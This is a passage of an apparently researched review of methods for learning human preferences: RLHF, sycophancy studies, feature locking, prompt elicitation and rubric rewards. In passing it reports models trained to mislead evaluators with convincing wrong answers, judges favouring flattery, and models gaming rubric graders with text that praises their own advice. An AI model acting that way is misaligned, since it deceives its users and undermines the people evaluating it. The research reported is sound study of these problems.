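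They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They didn't repeat the test with human evaluators. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, in which they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

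Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They say many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that people with little time can't check a long article either. The original experiment shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't distinguish them from right ones. But it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a reward model that could see the passage made answers more accurate.

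### Unclear criteria or too little information

That 72% is also evidence that human comparisons can make a model more useful. The reward model had learned from ordinary preferences between chatbot answers, yet training on its scores made the language model better at questions with known answers. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated a model's answers more highly after RLHF, but this is weaker evidence because RLHF trains for high ratings. In OpenAI's early work, the backflip that a simulated robot learned from people's choices looked more elegant than one based on a formula that took the researchers two hours to write.

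When RLHF goes wrong, the people choosing may have lacked a clear criterion, or the time or knowledge to apply it. Sharma and colleagues ran experiments that help to separate these causes. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated answers that either corrected each one or agreed with it convincingly. Five people compared each pair of answers without internet access. They usually chose a correction that explained the mistake, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were probably unsure which answer was true, rather than flattered by the agreement, because they hadn't expressed the misconception themselves.

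In another test, the researchers told a model to agree with the user and had it generate 4,096 answers to each misconception. They selected the best answer in three ways. The first used Claude 2's reward model. The second used the same model but added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation. The third used an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer.

Asking for truthfulness clarified the criterion without adding knowledge, and it made the selections somewhat more truthful. The ideal judge did much better. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers selected by the ordinary reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge. Lack of knowledge therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than the unclear criterion, at least for this reward model on questions of fact.

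Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. These results show what a perfectly informed evaluator could achieve, but developers can't use this method when nobody knows the right answer.

AI models might help people check answers by criticising them, writing tests, breaking a task into smaller parts or debating each other. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors, and instead tested a detector that looks for signs of a wrong answer in a model's internal activity. The detector was almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but hardly better than chance on those from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF model.

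An AI assistant can also have its own biases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare answers, the models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A person who followed the models' advice would have rewarded flattery more often.

Better information helps most when people can check a fact, such as whether the hand is holding the object or the program works. It is less clear what information would have changed users' thumbs-up clicks on GPT-4o's answers. Users could see that an answer was supportive, and many presumably wanted that, but they couldn't yet know whether they would be glad of the advice a month later.

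## Combining choices with stated criteria

A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked an answer's accuracy, tone or length. Users often know at least part of the reason and could say so. Some systems let them state their criteria, while others write the criteria for them based on their choices or comments.

### Locking a feature

Takagi describes a face-drawing system in which the user can lock a feature that already looks right, such as the nose. The program then keeps the genes for the nose fixed while crossover and mutation continue to vary the rest of the face.

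Locking also makes the search smaller. In FacePrints, the program for witnesses, locking one of the five features cuts the number of possible faces from about 34 billion to 268 million, and locking two leaves about 2 million.

In return, the user has to judge the parts of each face as well as the whole, and tell the program what to keep. When people tried this, each operation took 30% longer, but the full search took less time and the final face was significantly closer to the target.

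These people had a particular face to match, so a nose that was right early on stayed right. Locking is riskier for someone without a fixed goal. If the Picbreeder user breeding alien faces had locked the eyes, those eyes could never have turned into the wheels of a car. Locking also works only for features that the program stores separately. In an image generator, a single number may affect a face's hair, lighting and apparent age.

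Takagi also describes a way for users to guide the search without naming a feature. The program arranges the candidates on a flat map according to their genes and shows how well each one scored. The user picks a promising spot, and the program adds one candidate from there, so a bad guess wastes only that candidate. On mathematical test functions, a population of 20 with such a map did about as well as a population of 100 to 1,000 without one.

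### Questions illustrated with pictures

Image generators work from written descriptions, so users can state any criterion they can put into words. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, describe a system that helps users put their criteria into words. In their example, a user asks for an app icon for hiking, and the system shows a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail as options for the main element. Each click adds a requirement to a list that the user can edit, and a language model turns the list into a detailed prompt.

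The pictures for each question start from the same random noise, and their prompts differ only in the feature the question is about. A click is therefore easier to interpret than a choice between two finished images that differ in many ways.

To decide what to ask next, a language model imagines various complete pictures that would satisfy the list so far. If a feature $v$ has the value $s_i$ with probability $p_i$ in these pictures, the value of asking about it is

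$$\alpha_v \times \Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $\alpha_v$ is how much the feature affects the result. The part in brackets measures uncertainty about the answer. Using logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for two equally likely answers and 0.47 if one answer has a 90% chance. The program would ask the more predictable question only if that feature mattered more than twice as much.

The researchers tested the system on 128 people, who each had up to 15 minutes to create an image of their own idea for a given task, such as a poster or a logo. Half answered the system's questions and half wrote and revised their own prompts. Those who answered questions gave 19.8% higher ratings for how well the system aligned with what they wanted. They needed an average of 4.88 attempts at the finished image, compared with 8.06 for the others, and didn't report significantly more effort.

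The 4.88 attempts don't include the pictures that illustrated the questions. People answered about 11 questions each, so they may have looked at more images altogether. The experiment also can't show whether the questions, the editable list or the longer prompts caused the difference.

In one set of tests, a language model simulated the user and answered questions with a target in mind. On professional design tasks, one measure of similarity to the target was 0.47 with the original prompt, 0.51 when a language model rewrote the prompt without asking questions, 0.60 when a language model chose its own questions, and 0.61 with the formula. This suggests that most of the improvement came from asking questions at all.

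The formula assumes that the user already has a preference to find. One participant said that a question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that". The question may have uncovered that preference or created it. Another participant asked for a large bedroom with a fireplace, a four-poster bed and big windows, and ended up with a 160-word description that included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture. The description presents the lights as being as definite a preference as the fireplace.

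Users could delete such a requirement, but they rarely edited the list. Adding or changing requirements made up 13% of their actions. Some wanted to skip questions, which would have kept answers they didn't care about off the list.

### Working out features from likes and dislikes

In *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user sees eight images in each round and marks which ones they like and dislike. A vision-language model labels every image using a fixed list of 26 features, such as art style, camera angle and brightness. The program then works out which features the liked images have in common, without asking the user about features.

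Suppose the user likes three of the eight images, including two watercolours, and dislikes five, including one watercolour. The *odds ratio* for watercolour is

$$\frac{\text{liked watercolours} \times \text{disliked others}}{\text{disliked watercolours} \times \text{liked others}} = \frac{2 \times 4}{1 \times 1} = 8.$$

An odds ratio above 1 suggests that the user likes watercolours. Eight images are weak evidence, so the program starts each of the four counts at 1, which lowers the ratio to about 3.7. It also gives less weight to rounds in which nearly all or hardly any of the images were watercolours, because those rounds reveal little about whether the user likes them. When the program writes the next prompts, it picks each style with a probability proportional to that style's odds ratio.

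The program settles the features in three stages: overall style and mood, then composition and lighting, then fine details. If an image has the right style, the user can lock everything in that stage and move on. Otherwise, the program locks a feature once its best value has stayed the same for four rounds.

Fifteen people each used the system to match ten target images, with at most 15 rounds per target. They also used APPO, an earlier system in which a language model infers what the user wants from all the clicks. The table also includes a version of the new system without the three stages. Higher similarity is better.

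| System | Rounds needed | Similarity of content | Similarity of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPO | 13.93 | 0.831 | 0.216 |
| Odds ratios with three stages | 11.20 | 0.865 | 0.314 |
| Odds ratios without stages | 14.63 | 0.755 | 0.149 |

Without the stages, the new system did worse than APPO, so the statistics alone don't explain its advantage. Participants said they had to keep switching their attention between features. When they picked an image for its lighting, the program also rewarded its composition, just as a search for blue shapes can reward roundness by accident. The stages limit this by settling one group of features at a time.

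In a second experiment, the same people worked from their own ideas instead of a target image. They again needed significantly fewer rounds than with APPO, and reported less mental effort and frustration.

The researchers told participants to keep their preferences stable and to judge the whole image instead of one appealing detail. These instructions exclude much of what makes vague criteria difficult. If a user's idea of the right style changes in the third stage, the style is already locked. The system also can't learn a preference for anything outside its 26 features. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest letting a model add features during the search. Users don't have to understand the individual features, which saves effort but makes a wrong inference harder for them to notice.

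### Criteria that a model adds during training

Developers can also train a language model with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. Another model checks which criteria each answer meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers that do so both get full marks, although one adds a technically correct but irrelevant remark about acids and the other usefully points out that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Models can also learn to exploit a fixed rubric, for instance by including text that tells the grader the advice is highly relevant.

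The researchers therefore added criteria during training. At each step, the AI model o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to the same question, one from the model in training and one from an earlier version. It turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into about eight new criteria. People wrote the original rubrics but made none of these comparisons. This resembles criteria drift, with a model revising the standard in response to new outputs.

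The results below come from AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model. The last column corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written criteria only | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
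| Plus criteria from pairs, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Adding criteria from pairs raised the win rate by up to 8.6 percentage points over the human-written rubrics, but by at most 3.5 points after correcting for answer length. The human-written rubrics gave no improvement on the corrected measure. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from longer answers. On difficult science questions with known answers, the new criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to as much as 38.1%.

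Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose an answer's true quality is

$$U = \sum_{\text{listed}} w_k f_k + \sum_{\text{missing}} w_k f_k,$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $f_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric measures only the first sum, so its error can't exceed the total size of the missing weights. Moving a criterion from the missing list to the rubric lowers this limit.

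The argument works only if the new criterion belongs in the formula for $U$. If o3-mini generates one that doesn't and gives it a weight of 5, the rubric can be wrong by up to 5 more points. The comparisons show how two answers differ, but o3-mini still has to determine which differences matter to people.

### Learning criteria from a reviewer's comments

Comments can give better evidence than choices of what matters to someone. A reviewer who writes "needs a citation" beside a sentence identifies both the problem and its location. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) used such comments to write rubrics. Each criterion includes examples and a description of when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria.

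A language model drafts the rubric from some of the comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer said about particular passages. Another model compares each prediction with the real comment and scores it from 0 to 10. The first model then revises the rubric after seeing which criteria led to good and bad predictions. The researchers repeated this for ten rounds and tested the resulting rubric on documents the model hadn't used.

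The average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 after revision. But only two of the nine tasks used comments that people had written. In the other seven, a language model generated the documents and comments from existing criteria.

| Source of the comments | Without a rubric | With the revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People reviewing research proposals | 3.00 | 3.42 |
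| People reviewing essays | 7.98 | 8.71 |
| Average of the seven constructed tasks | 2.16 | 4.60 |

The gain was much larger in the constructed tasks, where the method had a definite set of criteria to recover. Human reviewers may be less consistent or rely on knowledge that isn't in the comments.

For six of the constructed tasks, Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned rubrics with the original criteria. An AI judge scored *coverage*, or how many of the important criteria the rubric included, and *precision*, or how well it avoided inappropriate ones. Revision raised coverage by an average of 1.17 points out of 10 and lowered precision by 0.19. The results varied by task. Coverage rose 3.80 points in the health task, while precision fell 1.06 in the cybersecurity task. A longer rubric is more likely to include both the criteria that matter to the expert and some that don't.

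The rubric for research proposals grew from five criteria to nine. The new criteria covered problems such as unclear wording and literature reviews that only list papers. A reviewer could read the criteria and delete any that seemed wrong, although the experiment didn't include that step. The experiment also told the model which passages had comments, so it can't show whether the rubric would predict which passages a reviewer would not comment on.

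### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The main objection to written criteria is that people may not know why they chose something. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people can give detailed reasons for choices they never made. Nisbett and Wilson, who ran the stockings experiment, argued that people explain their choices with general theories about what ought to matter, so their explanations are right only when the theory happens to be right (summarised in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). A sofa buyer might say "comfort" because people generally want comfortable sofas, even if colour decided the choice.

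Asking someone to approve a list of criteria doesn't answer this objection, because they may be most likely to approve a reason that is plausible but false.

Chen and colleagues compared the qualities people said they valued with how they rated answers, using PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings discussed earlier. In PRISM, 1,396 people first said how important seven qualities were to them, including factual accuracy, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Features the survey hadn't asked about, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as the researchers' text measures of the seven qualities.

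People who said a quality was important to them favoured answers from models that other people considered strong on that quality, but not answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. Someone may reward what they see as creativity, for example, while a formula based on an answer's wording measures it badly. A poor match between stated criteria and choices can therefore come from poor measurement as well as from a lack of self-knowledge.

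Concrete requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Requests for shorter answers were informative even when people had made them in earlier conversations, so the requests weren't just reactions to the answer being rated. It is also easier to check whether an answer is shorter than whether it is creative.

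The practical benefit was small. Information about the individual improved predictions of unseen choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11 points. But half the people had taken part in six or fewer conversations, so the researchers had little to learn from.

Other evidence is more favourable to people's own explanations. In five studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people chose between options with several attributes, then reported how they had decided. The researchers compared these reports with a mathematical model of each person's choices. Accuracy varied a lot but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This method requires attributes that researchers can list and measure, such as the price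 and size of a rental home. It is harder to list everything that might make someone choose a picture.

### Criteria that predict later judgements

A criterion can also be useful regardless of who wrote it. *CritiQ* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgements about which of two texts was better in quality, using 25 to 30 pairs each for computer code, mathematics and logic. AI models proposed criteria and used each one to judge the pairs. The program kept criteria that usually led to the same judgements as the human ones, rewrote those that sometimes did and discarded the rest.

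On new pairs, a model that judged by the final criteria and took a majority vote matched people's choices 87.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the same model without criteria. The researchers tested only pairs on which all three human judges had agreed, so the result is evidence about shared standards in fairly clear cases, not about one person's taste.

When a model wrote criteria without starting from ones in earlier research or revising them to fit human judgements, accuracy was 75.9%, no better than with no criteria, so plausible criteria were not enough. Revising the criteria to fit about 30 human choices, still without starting from earlier research, raised accuracy to 83.8%.

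Even so, a criterion that predicts choices may not be the reason for them. If the dark sofas in a catalogue also have softer cushions, "looks comfortable" will predict the choices of someone who cares only about colour. The criterion will stop predicting that person's choices when a program generates pale sofas with soft cushions. The risk is greater when the program searches for candidates that meet the criterion as fully as possible, because the search can separate features that used to occur together.

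### A test that could decide

Researchers could settle the question by testing the stated reason separately from other explanations. Suppose someone choosing between pairs of sofas says that they like comfortable ones, while a statistical model of their choices suggests that they prefer dark ones. The next pairs should differ only in comfort or only in colour, such as two equally dark sofas with different cushions, or the same sofa in dark and light fabric. If the choices depend on the cushions, the stated criterion was real, but if they depend on the colour, it was a plausible invention, however well it predicted the earlier choices.

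The test should also include criteria written by strangers who haven't seen the person's choices. Suppose the person gives the same answer to 85% of repeated pairs, and their own criterion predicts 75% of their choices on new pairs. If a stranger's criterion predicts 74%, the person's criterion adds almost nothing to common sense. If the stranger's predicts only 60%, the person knows something about their own taste that the stranger doesn't.

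Writing down a criterion might change people's later choices, because they may try to choose consistently with it. To check, researchers could give everyone the same final pairs but ask half the participants for their criteria only after they choose. If the criteria predicted choices well only for participants who stated them first, stating them probably shaped their preferences.

A system like Adaptive Prompt Elicitation could run a small version of this test during ordinary use, since it already makes pictures that differ in one requirement. After the user approves the bedroom, the program could show it with and without the lights under the furniture, unlabeled and in random order. If the user has no consistent preference over several such pairs, the program can remove the lights from its list of requirements.
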